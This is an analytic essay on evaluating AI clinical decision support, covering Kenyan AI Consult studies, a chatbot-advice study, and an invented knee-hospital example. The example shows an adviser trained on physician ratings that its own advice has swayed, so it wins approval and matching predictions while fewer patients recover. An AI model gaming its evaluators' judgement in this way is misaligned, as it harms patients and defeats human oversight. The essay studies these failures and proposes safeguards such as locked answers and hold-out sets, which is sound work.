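From March onwards, when Penda was coaching officers to use the tool, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group (95% confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7 to 18). The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in one in 14. Those figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%.

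Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa was only 0.23 for diagnosis and 0.22 for treatment). Random disagreement tends to shrink a difference between two groups, so it does not explain the gains. But if most raters prefer detailed notes, that shared preference could produce a difference.

Penda's staff also phoned patients eight days after the visit and reached 39% of them. Among those reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.23). Unplanned return visits were about equally common in both groups.

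The physicians' ratings and the patients' reports measure very different things. The physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, yet only about one patient in 25 felt no better a week later. Most of the errors therefore made no difference that patients noticed within the week.

The patients' reports are also an imperfect measure of good care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to look for care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were judging whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. An officer who stops prescribing useless antibiotics may therefore give better care but leave patients less satisfied.

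### GPT-4.1 and o3 as raters

Korom and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and o3 the same rating instructions as the physicians. GPT-4.1 is also the model that grades HealthBench. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the AI group according to each rater.

| Part of the visit | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.8% | 46.5% | 46.4% |
| Investigations | 10.3% | 9.9% | 13.7% |
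| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 19.4% | 16.4% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 21.5% | 19.1% |

The models' ratings showed a bigger improvement than the physicians' ratings in history and treatment, but about the same improvement in investigations and diagnosis. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law as a possible reason, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people work towards it. Officers with AI Consult had been revising their notes until GPT-4o no longer flagged problems, and GPT-4.1 and o3, which come from the same company, may well rate notes by the same criteria.

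Penda gave the officers good reason to clear GPT-4o's red alerts. Penda tracked how often each officer finished a visit with a red alert unresolved, and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. For officers without the tool, Penda ran it silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. At the start, 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Once the coaching began, the share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed near 40% in the other. An officer can clear a red alert by treating the patient differently or by writing down something already done, and the statistic counts both.

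Greater consistency doesn't seem to explain why the models' ratings show larger gains than the physicians' do. If the models rate more consistently, random error shrinks their estimates less, but that should have enlarged the gains in all four parts of the visit, and it didn't. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more often than they agreed with each other. As with HealthBench, that doesn't rule out a consistent bias, here towards notes that GPT-4o helped to shape.

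### A randomised trial with 103 clinical officers

The second study began four days after the first ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial, which randomised officers rather than individual patients. At 16 Penda clinics, 52 officers worked with AI Consult and 51 without it. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial.

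The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Two physicians from a panel of six then judged each reported event, without knowing the patient's group or seeing the tool's output. Treatment failure is therefore also partly an expert judgement, though it is based on what happened to the patient.

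The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits and gave clearly better ratings to officers with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.68 times for the completeness of the note and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. If 60% of treatment plans written without AI Consult had satisfied the panel, an odds ratio of 1.71 would mean that about 72% of those written with it did.

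Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), favouring the tool. Hospital admissions and deaths together totalled 14 in the AI group and 17 in the control group, too few to support a conclusion.

### How more failures became a ratio below 1

The raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool. The adjusted one comes from a model of the form

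$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI} + u_{\text{clinic}} + v_{\text{officer}},$$

where $p$ is a patient's chance of treatment failure and $\text{AI}$ is 1 if the officer had the tool and 0 if not. The terms $u$ and $v$ let every clinic and every officer have a higher or lower failure rate for reasons unrelated to the tool. The adjusted odds ratio is $e^{\beta}$, and it mostly reflects comparisons between patients at the same clinic.

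The clinic term matters because the two groups came from different mixtures of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where most patients saw an officer with the tool, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is.

Two invented clinics show how this can reverse a result:

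| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 84 of 2,800 fail (3%) | 48 of 1,200 fail (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 9 of 1,200 fail (0.75%) | 28 of 2,800 fail (1%) |
| Both clinics | 93 of 4,000 fail (2.3%) | 76 of 4,000 fail (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a quarter in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic with sicker patients. The officer term can also make the model's result differ from the raw rates. One busy officer with many failures counts as much in the raw rates as several colleagues who see fewer patients, and the model gives that officer less weight.

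This probably explains the trial's results, but the uneven numbers don't prove it, because the clinics with more AI patients would also need to have had more failures. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. That fits the explanation, but the support is weaker than the count suggests, because their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

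The adjusted ratio is the fairer comparison, but it is still uncertain. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Eight more patients had treatment failures in the AI group than in the other group, though a reader could easily take the article to mean that fewer did. The 23% is the estimated reduction in the odds of failure after adjusting for clinic and officer, and the data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

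### Mild illness, a short follow-up and fuller notes

The simplest explanation for the gap between ratings and outcomes is that the trial was too small. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a much larger effect than the ratings suggested. If the physicians in the 2025 study were exactly right, and preventing 13% of treatment errors also prevented 13% of treatment failures, failures would fall from 20 to 17.4 per 1,000 patients. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 85,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting this, and nearly 130,000 with the researchers' allowance for patients seen by the same officer. Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, gave Michigan Public a similar figure of about 139,000.

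Much of primary care also deals with illnesses that pass by themselves. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, says that better reasoning may change outcomes only a little when many patients need little treatment. Officers also often did not follow the advice fully. In the 1,000 red alerts the panel reviewed, they followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in the rest.

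The 14-day window could also hide benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. She got a yellow alert to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If the boy had gone home without the check, a phone call two weeks later might well have found nothing wrong.

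But a longer follow-up would reveal more benefit only if officers with the tool had done more about slow-moving diseases, and the trial found no sign that they had for the most common ones. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% in the control group. The odds ratio was 0.85, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.08, which makes a large increase unlikely. Similar shares of patients with diagnosed diabetes started treatment in both groups. The case for delayed benefit therefore rests mainly on rarer findings like the heart murmur.

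The remaining possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. In both studies, the raters judged officers by their notes, and AI Consult reads the same notes and flags missing information. In the 2025 study, officers with the tool wrote about 600 characters per note, compared with 490 for those without it, and the physicians rating the notes found the largest improvement in history-taking. A fuller history can also raise the other scores. If an officer learns that a patient has been vomiting but doesn't record it, the treatment may seem odd to a rater who would have found it sensible had the note mentioned the vomiting. In the trial, officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into their notes.

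The panel preferred the treatment plans of officers with the tool, but separate checks on antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs and malnutrition found no significant differences between the groups. These checks covered few patients, so they could have missed a real difference. Patients in both groups were equally satisfied in a survey that asked, among other things, how thorough the consultation was. Most gave high scores, which left little room for improvement.

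Better notes can't fully explain these results, however. In the 2025 study, raters found fewer wrong main diagnoses and fewer inappropriate medicines, as well as fewer missing details. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, more than the 4 cents GPT-4o cost. The researchers added the spending analysis after the trial, but a change in what patients buy at the pharmacy is hard to attribute to better notes.

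Earlier use of the tool may also have narrowed the differences between the groups. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits in which an officer's first draft triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, so officers seem to have learned what would trigger one. Unless the trial kept everyone in their old group, some of its control officers had been using AI Consult only days before. Their earlier use would weaken the measured effect on both notes and patients, so it doesn't explain why only the notes visibly improved.

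The most plausible reading is that AI Consult has a small real benefit, since the trial could have missed a benefit of the size the ratings imply. But the ratings don't show how large it is. The odds ratio of 1.7 could come from officers treating patients better, describing the same treatment better, or both, and neither study compared the notes with what happened in the consulting room.

### No anchored raters and no retraining

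Neither study compared ratings made with and without AI advice, so neither could show whether the advice anchored the raters. The physicians in 2025 judged the officers' finished notes without seeing the tool's output or knowing that the tool existed. For the trial, the University of Birmingham states that the panel rated the notes without knowing whether the officer had used AI. Agweyu and colleagues explicitly report this blinding only for the judgements of treatment failure.

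The panel did read the advice when it reviewed the 1,000 red alerts. It rated 92% of the alerts definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and judged officers' decisions to follow or not follow them unjustified in 72% of cases. The physicians had just read a confident recommendation, which may have made them harsher on officers who ignored it. Their judgements may equally have been right, but there are no ratings made without the advice to compare them with.

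Blinding hides which group a note came from, but not its wording. Even without anchoring, a physician who preferred a clear, complete treatment plan may sometimes have been rewarding sentences that GPT-4o wrote.

AI Consult is a general model with a long prompt, and nobody trained it on these ratings. Penda adjusted the prompt during the first month of the 2025 study, mostly to stop needless alerts, but it did so in response to officers' feedback, not the physicians' scores. The Kenyan studies are therefore evidence that experts can clearly prefer the work done with a tool while its benefit to patients remains unproven. Because nobody optimised AI Consult for such ratings, the studies are not evidence that doing so makes patients worse off.

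### Personal advice that people followed

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found a similar gap with advice that people took directly from a chatbot. The study randomly assigned 2,302 people to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group talked about hobbies.

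Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. Even when the suggested action was serious, more than 60% said they had followed it. But right after the conversation, their well-being was slightly worse than that of the people who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the difference had gone.

People who followed the advice reported higher well-being than those who didn't, by 0.11 on the study's combined scale. In the hobby group, people who followed the chatbot's suggestions also did better, by 0.17. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to take advice and to feel better. A company that looked only at its own users could still present the 0.11 difference as proof that the advice works.

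The study measured how readily people followed advice rather than how highly experts rated it, so it is only loosely comparable to the Kenyan studies. People reported their own behaviour and mood after a single conversation, and a filter replaced any message it classed as harmful. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the result can't be used to tell how they would have fared without a conversation.

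## A worked example in which both checks fail

Physicians in the Kenyan trial preferred treatment plans written with AI Consult, but nobody trained the tool on their ratings. A hospital that did train a tool on such ratings could end up with one that physicians approve of and that predicts recovery accurately but leaves patients worse off. The calculation below uses invented numbers to show how.

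At the knee hospital, 70 of the 100 fitter patients recover well in the intensive programme. Of the 100 frailer patients, 50 would recover well in the programme and 30 with ordinary physiotherapy. This time the hospital has a place for everyone, so withholding the programme from frailer patients lowers their recovery rate without helping anyone else. The adviser still recommends ordinary physiotherapy for them because their prognosis is poor.

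### Ten physicians in a hundred

A hundred physicians compare the two recommendations for a frail patient without seeing the adviser's choice. Of these, 60 prefer the programme and 40 prefer ordinary physiotherapy, perhaps because they think the programme is too hard on frail people. The fitted score for ordinary physiotherapy minus the score for the programme is $\ln(40/60) \approx -0.41$, so the reward model favours the programme.

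If the physicians see the adviser's recommendation first and half of the 60 switch without learning anything new about the patient, 70 prefer ordinary physiotherapy. The gap becomes $\ln(70/30) \approx +0.85$, and the reward model scores the harmful advice higher.

Far fewer physicians need to switch for the sign to change. Let $q$ be the share who prefer the harmful advice unaided, and $s$ the share of the others who switch on seeing it. The gap is zero when the physicians are evenly split:

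$$q+(1-q)\,s=\tfrac12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s=\frac{1-2q}{2(1-q)}.$$

With $q = 0.4$, the threshold is one sixth, or 10 of the 60. If only 20% preferred the harmful advice unaided, three eighths of the others would have to switch. So advice reverses the ratings most easily when physicians are already divided.

Measured switching rates fall both above and below one sixth. In the small study of brain scans, inexperienced readers lost well over half of their correct readings when shown false AI annotations, moderately experienced readers lost about a fifth, and very experienced readers lost none. *EduPanel* (2026) measured switching in the same people by having 12 experts in Taiwan score teaching videos before and after seeing an AI's scores. The researchers had shifted some of the AI's scores by at least two points. The test of whether experts spotted these errors left out cases without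 a clear expert consensus, where the fewest experts need to switch.

Combining several physicians' ratings doesn't protect against this. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes combining ratings as a normal step when more than one person ranks an output. If the hospital records only the majority vote of five physicians, the threshold is still one sixth, but a 70% preference becomes 84% and the gap grows from 0.85 to 1.64.

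### Approved and accurate

Before using the reward model, the hospital tests it on ratings kept out of the training data. These ratings were also collected with the advice in view, so 70% of them also favour ordinary physiotherapy. The table compares this reward model with one trained on unassisted ratings, using the average loss from the first section (lower is better).

| Reward model trained on | Loss on ratings made with the advice | Loss on ratings made without it |
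|---|---|---|
| Ratings made with the advice | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Ratings made without the advice | 0.79 | 0.67 |

A hospital that has only the ratings in the middle column would reject the reward model that favours the better treatment.

The hospital then trains the adviser against the reward model it kept. The adviser recommends ordinary physiotherapy for every frailer patient, and the doctors follow the recommendation. The number of patients who recover well falls from 120 to 100, but the AUC rises, as calculated earlier. Once the hospital retrains its prediction model, the predictions also match the records.

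The same advice influenced both the ratings and the records, so the agreement between the two checks adds very little here, although two checks that agree are usually more convincing than one.

### From poor recoveries to physicians' beliefs

The hospital could hide the advice from its raters, which would bring the ratings back to 40% if their beliefs hadn't changed. But the physicians have spent months treating frailer patients who all had ordinary physiotherapy and mostly recovered badly. If this experience persuades a third of the 60 who favoured the programme to oppose it, 60% of physicians will prefer to withhold it without seeing any advice. The gap from these blind ratings is $\ln(60/40) \approx +0.41$, as large as at the start but with the opposite sign.

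Experience and visible advice can also reverse the ratings together, even if neither would alone. If experience persuades a tenth of the 60 to switch, and seeing the advice persuades a tenth of the remaining 54, about 51 of the 100 physicians favour ordinary physiotherapy.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* explains why experience might mislead doctors. A doctor who gives a drug to a patient with an unknown allergy sees the reaction and learns from it, but a doctor who withdraws life support gets no such signal if the prognosis was wrong. The article argues that people learn from such feedback without noticing, so they can learn to repeat a mistake as though it were correct. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about coma patients. Both articles make conceptual arguments and don't measure what doctors come to believe.

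At the knee hospital, poor recoveries could also persuade physicians that frailer patients should be in the programme. The records show that 70% of fitter patients recover in the programme and 30% of frailer patients recover without it. Half of that 40-point difference comes from frailty and half from the treatment. A physician who attributes the whole difference to frailty may conclude that the programme would be wasted on frailer patients, but one who blames the physiotherapy would want to send them to the programme. Physicians who remember that half of the frailer patients used to recover have good reason to blame the physiotherapy. Those who joined later don't remember this, so staff turnover could speed up the drift.

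Experiments on related questions give mixed support. In *The road not taken* (Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues, 2026), 601 people drew coloured balls from two bags with identical contents. The researchers first showed them 12 draws from one bag and 4 from the other, which led them to believe that the bags differed. The participants then made 84 draws of their own, each time seeing only the result from the bag they chose. When they played to avoid losses and losses were rare, they still thought the bags differed by 7 percentage points, down from 9 before their own draws. The false belief disappeared when losses were common.

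When participants played for gains and gains were frequent, the remaining difference was 4 points and not statistically significant. The gap between 4 and 7 points is small enough that chance could explain the contrast between gains and losses. The participants could also try the other bag whenever they liked, whereas physicians at the knee hospital never see a frail patient in the programme. But physicians have colleagues, journals and clinical training to correct them.

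*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) describes a game that counts against the idea that people automatically come to believe predictions that come true. For five rounds, 201 people chose between taking one box or two, after hearing that an AI had predicted their choice and filled one of the boxes accordingly. The AI made the same prediction every time. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their choices, but their estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58%. However, five rounds is short, and the question was about trust in the AI, not which treatment works.

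Doctors' own prognoses are closer to the hospital's situation. According to *Burying our mistakes*, research suggests that physicians tend to be too pessimistic about patients with severe brain injuries. We would expect this pessimism if they had learned partly from patients whose treatment ended early. But the article stresses that physicians' values influence treatment decisions, and the pessimism could have other causes.

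The drift to 60% is therefore an assumption. The hospital could check for such drift by giving its physicians the same cases every year. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists changing labels as a common source of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Repeated cases would show that support for withholding had risen, but not whether the physicians had been misled or had learned something true.

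### Better advice, weaker compliance

Suppose instead that ordinary physiotherapy is better for frailer patients, because the programme exhausts them, and that 60% of them recover with ordinary physiotherapy. As before, 40% of physicians favour it unaided, 70% favour it after seeing the advice, and the held-out ratings agree. The switch now raises the number of patients who recover from 120 to 130, but the AUC falls from 0.60 to 0.55. The hospital would get the same ratings for good advice as for bad, and a worse AUC for the good advice.

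If physicians follow the harmful advice for only a quarter of frailer patients, chosen at random, 45% of the group recover instead of 50%, a fall small enough to be mistaken for chance. Their beliefs should also drift less, because they still see 75 frail patients a year in the programme.

But weak compliance can make a pilot study misleading. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated judges who trust an algorithm less when its recommendations are inaccurate, and found that low accuracy led to an underestimate of how much the algorithm affects decisions. If the knee hospital tests its adviser while the doctors still distrust it, the hospital may similarly underestimate the harm the adviser will do once they follow it.

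Physicians who resist the advice can stop the process at the start. If only a tenth of the 60 switch and their beliefs haven't drifted, 46% prefer ordinary physiotherapy. The gap is −0.16, so the reward model still favours the programme.

### When retraining corrects the advice

The example has so far assumed that half of the physicians who disagree with the advice switch to supporting it, however slightly the reward model favours it. This gives the hospital two stable points. An adviser that recommends ordinary physiotherapy gets 70% support and keeps recommending it. If the first adviser had recommended the programme instead, half of the 40 physicians who disagreed would have switched, and the resulting 80% support would have kept the adviser recommending the programme.

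The result can be different if the pull on physicians depends on how strongly the reward model favours the advice. Hardt analyses this kind of influence, and one version of the mathematics fits paired comparisons. Let $h_t$ be the reward gap in round $t$, $a$ the gap that unassisted ratings would give, and $b$ the strength of the adviser's pull. If physicians prefer ordinary physiotherapy with probability $\sigma(a+b\,h_t)$, retraining gives

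$$h_{t+1}=a+b\,h_t.$$

With $a=-0.41$, $b=0.5$ and a starting gap of 0.85, the next three gaps are 0.02, −0.40 and −0.60, and later gaps approach −0.81. The harmful advice loses its lead after two rounds. With $b=1.5$, the gap grows from 0.85 to 0.87 and keeps growing.

In that case, the hospital could still correct the advice by halving each fitted gap before using it. The gaps would then be 0.43, 0.12 and −0.11, again approaching −0.81. In Hardt's least-squares version, a penalty on large predictions has the same effect.

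This may not work in a real hospital, for two reasons. First, after heavy training, an adviser may write an equally confident recommendation whether the reward gap is 0.02 or 2. Physicians who read only the text would then respond as in the version with two stable points. Second, the correction relies on $a$, the physicians' own leaning. If poor recoveries move $a$ from −0.41 to +0.41, retraining with $b=0.5$ approaches +0.81. In Hardt's analysis of signals that change over time, the model also ends up following the signal to wherever it settles.

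The hospital can protect the physicians' own judgement by keeping some frailer patients in the programme whatever the adviser recommends. If it chose 20 of the 100 at random, about 10 of them would recover, compared with 24 of the other 80. Chance could explain that difference after one year, but probably not after three years of similar results. Physicians would also have a reason to blame the physiotherapy for the poor recoveries.

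This group has to consist of frailer patients, since fitter ones get the programme anyway. Wei and colleagues found a similar advantage in choosing where fresh data go. When they concentrated real images on the four categories they wanted to protect, each of those categories stayed above 8% of the output, although only a third of the training data was real. When they spread real images evenly over all ten categories, even training data that was half real was not enough.

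Keeping old ratings can slow the correction. Suppose a tenth of each round's ratings come from physicians whom the adviser has never influenced, and the rest repeat its advice. Applied to ratings, Hardt's results imply that an adviser retrained only on the latest round closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its advice and the independent physicians' view each round, and halves the gap in about seven rounds. If the hospital keeps every old rating, the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve the gap. Wolf and colleagues found that pooling all rounds worked best, but their simulated rater never copied the adviser.

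### Predictions that fail at other hospitals

The developer may now want to sell the system to other hospitals. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a model trained on a sample works in a wider population when both react to its predictions. In the worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions while the population negates them. The paper calls the result an "empirical echo chamber".

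The knee hospital's retrained model predicts that 30% of frailer patients will recover, and 30% do, because the hospital withholds the programme from them. Other hospitals might respond to the same low prediction by giving these patients more help. If they use the programme, 50% recover. The model's average squared error for frailer patients is then 0.29 at those hospitals, compared with 0.21 at the first, so it scores worse at the hospitals where more of these patients recover.

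Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on such errors. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows, and another part grows with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to predictions. Adding patients from the same hospital doesn't remove the second part if the model affects the same share of them.

They illustrate this with data on 60,147 Germans who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, the records of 1,816 of them (3%) had changed. For a model retrained on the changed records, the limit on the extra error was about 0.30, of which 0.29 came from the changes and 0.01 from the sample size. This limit is loose, since predicting 50% for everyone gives a total error of 0.69 on the same scale. The researchers had no records of real predictions, and they present the figures as an illustration, not a measured effect.

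In a simulation with 41,585 job seekers, Rodemann and colleagues assigned job training to those with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed and assumed that the training always worked. The limit rose as more people got training, which illustrates the theory's central trade-off that the more a model changes people's outcomes, the less reliably a developer can learn from them. They find that the model trained before any predictions took effect has the tightest guarantee, and that later data help estimate how people react.

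At the knee hospital, this favours the original model, which still predicts 50% for frailer patients. But the theory assumes that small changes in a model have limited effects on the data. A treatment cut-off violates this assumption, because a small change in a prediction can move a whole group of patients from one treatment to the other. The theory is also about prediction error, not patients' benefit or physicians' ratings.

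### Evidence for the separate links

Experiments have measured the effect of wrong advice on professionals' judgements, and the colonoscopy studies looked for changes in their unaided skill. The audit of MedCalc-Bench measured the damage flawed labels do in training. Evidence that predictions change the records used for retraining comes mostly from simulations. The evidence that those records affect physicians' beliefs is the weakest.

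Searches of recent preprints found no study that measures the whole chain, though a medical journal may have published one. Such a study would have to follow the same physicians, patients and adviser through several rounds of retraining.

Some studies cover part of the loop. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) trained five generations of models on medical text. Each generation after the first was trained only on reports written by the previous one, so physicians' ratings had no role in the loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulated people who passed an AI's reports back to it over three rounds without adding any evidence. They passed back more reports when they trusted the AI and its confidence was high. Training the AI to give less weight to repeated reports reduced the resulting errors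 by 65% to 91% on average, depending on the model and the measure. A physician's rating that merely repeats the AI's advice is much like one of these reports, because it adds no evidence.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested influence in the other direction, from clinicians to 21 models. When the researchers gave the models an expert's list of possible diagnoses, many of them repeated at least 30% more of its items. A physician who writes "too frail for the programme" in the notes might get the same view back from the adviser and mistake it for a second opinion. The study did not measure whether clinicians changed their decisions in response to the models.

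## Checks that the advice cannot influence

The knee hospital's ratings and recovery records both failed as tests of the advice because the adviser had influenced them. To learn whether the advice helps, the hospital needs judgements from physicians who haven't seen it and outcomes from patients whose doctors worked without it. Both take effort to obtain, and physicians who have worked with the adviser for a year may still be influenced by it when it is off.

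### An answer written before the advice appears

The easiest safeguard is to change the order of the work. A physician reads a frail patient's notes, chooses a programme, locks the choice, and then sees the adviser's recommendation. The hospital keeps both answers but trains its reward model only on the locked one.

The revised answer is no substitute. Researchers measure how far people move towards a suggestion with the weight on advice:

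$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{own answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{own answer}}.$$

Weight of advice measures how far someone moves from their own estimate toward the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, the average was 0.51, so participants ended up about halfway between their own estimate and the AI's. They moved toward the AI's estimate whether doing so made their own more accurate or less.

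Keeping both answers also lets a hospital count how many physicians switch, which it can't do from final answers alone. The number matters because, in the previous section's example, the reward model began to favour harmful advice once a sixth of the physicians who disagreed with that advice switched. If the correct answers later become known, the hospital can separate good switches from bad ones. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports this comparison for junior specialists who diagnosed cases alone and then reviewed an AI agent's suggestions. They corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors, and the corrections outweighed the right diagnoses they abandoned.

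More than half of the initial errors remained, though, and one reason may be that people are slow to give up an answer they have committed to. If so, having clinicians lock in an answer before they see the advice would protect the ratings but could make them less likely to use good advice on the ward. The hospital can limit this risk by asking for locked answers only on a sample of cases.

A locked answer also protects only the choice of treatment from the advice's influence, because nobody can rate the wording of a recommendation without reading it. The hospital could instead score the adviser by how often it matches the locked choices, but then the adviser would lose points wherever it was right and the physicians were wrong.

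### Raters who have never used the adviser

Hiding the advice doesn't help if months of watching frail patients recover badly have already changed what physicians believe. The hospital can check for this by sending the same cases to physicians elsewhere who have never worked with the adviser. Suppose 60 of 100 local physicians would withhold the programme from a frail patient, compared with 40 of 100 outside physicians. The gap would be 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6 to 34).

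A gap between the hospital's raters and outside raters is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure the adviser's influence, because outsiders may also follow different guidelines or be thinking of a worse rehabilitation unit. Raters who haven't been exposed to the advice will become harder to find as more hospitals adopt similar systems. They can also be wrong, so the hospital needs to know what happens to patients as well.

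### Patients whose doctors work without the model

A hold-out set is a group of patients whose doctors don't receive the model's predictions. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*. The hospital's other patients form the intervention set, and their doctors do receive predictions. Patients in both sets can get the same treatments. When the model needs updating, developers retrain it on the hold-out set alone, so it continues to predict what happens under ordinary care.

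Chislett and colleagues mainly want to keep models accurate. But if the hospital chooses the hold-out set at random, it can also estimate the benefit of the advice by comparing outcomes in that set with outcomes among its other patients.

Suppose the knee hospital holds out 40 of its 200 patients each year, half of them frail, and sends them all to the intensive programme as it did before it had a model. On average, 60% of them recover well, compared with 50% of the other 160. With exactly these rates in the first year, the estimated harm is 10 percentage points, and its standard error is

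$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{40}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{160}}\approx 0.087.$$

| Period | Recovered, held out | Recovered, with advice | Estimated harm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 24 of 40 | 80 of 160 | 10 points (−7 to 27) |
| Five years | 120 of 200 | 400 of 800 | 10 points (2 to 18) |

After one year, the data are still compatible with advice that raises recovery by 7 points. Holding out half the patients would help little, since the interval would still run from −4 to 24. The hospital needs more patients, so it would have to wait or join with other hospitals.

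A hold-out set can also fail without any sign in the data, because the doctors who treat the held-out patients see the advice for everyone else and may be influenced by it. Suppose that by the time of the comparison they have lost faith in the programme and send only 40% of the held-out frailer patients to it. Recovery in the hold-out set falls to 54%, and the estimated harm shrinks from 10 points to 4. Even with five years of data at those rates, the interval around that estimate would include zero.

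Withholding the model's advice from whole hospitals, which Chislett and colleagues call cluster sampling, keeps doctors who see the advice apart from those who don't. But a handful of hospitals may differ in many ways besides whether they use the model, and adding patients at the same hospitals doesn't remove those differences.

### How many patients to hold out

A larger hold-out set gives developers better data for retraining but leaves more patients without the model. A simple calculation, which assumes that the advice helps, shows the trade-off. Let each held-out patient lose a benefit $b$, and let the errors of a model retrained on $n$ held-out patients cost every other patient $a/n$. With $N$ patients in all, the total loss is

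$$bn + (N-n)\frac{a}{n}, \qquad \text{which is smallest at} \qquad n=\sqrt{\frac{aN}{b}}.$$

If the number of patients quadruples, the best hold-out set only doubles in size, so a national health service needs to hold out a much smaller share of its patients than one hospital does. If the advice is harmful, $b$ is negative and the best hold-out set includes every patient. To choose the size this way, the hospital therefore has to assume an answer to the question it wants to test.

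Real models won't follow this formula exactly. Chislett and colleagues also note that existing analyses assume simple random sampling, and they treat a precise comparison with other sampling methods as an open problem.

### Is it fair to withhold a prediction?

The objection to hold-out sets is that a doctor should use whatever helps the patient, while the hospital is withholding predictions from some patients for the sake of others. Those patients may reasonably expect a prediction and not know that the hospital has withheld it. Asking for consent would solve part of this problem, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data could work poorly for everyone else.

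Chislett and colleagues reply that going without a hold-out set also hurts people. A model retrained on patients it has already helped will underestimate the danger to similar patients, and the harm grows with every patient who gets a misleading score. They think whether a hold-out set is justified depends on what the model predicts. SPARRA, a Scottish model, estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. The score is only one of many things a family doctor considers, so any harm from withholding it would probably be small and slow. They judge a hold-out set much harder to defend for the Epic Sepsis Model, which updates its warnings every 15 minutes for patients who could die within hours. They call withholding those scores "a gross violation of widely accepted clinical research ethics".

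That verdict depends on the warnings being useful. Chislett and colleagues assume that patients generally benefit from more accurate models, which is false at the knee hospital. The Epic model also did poorly in an outside evaluation. Withholding a warning that mostly interrupts the staff might be defensible, although withholding a proven warning from a patient with sepsis would not be.

They also argue that hold-out sets lack equipoise, the real uncertainty about which treatment is better that justifies randomising patients in a trial. In their view, either the model has been shown to help, so patients are worse off without it, or it is no better than ordinary care and nobody should use it. They allow for uncertainty only when a model is new. But many hospitals use models whose effect on patients nobody has measured, and retraining can make an earlier trial out of date. The real uncertainty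 in those hospitals strengthens the case for a hold-out set.

### Randomising who sees the advice

Researchers can also show the advice for a random subset of the patients a doctor sees each day. This gives a large sample quickly, but it assumes that advice shown for earlier patients does not affect how the doctor handles later ones.

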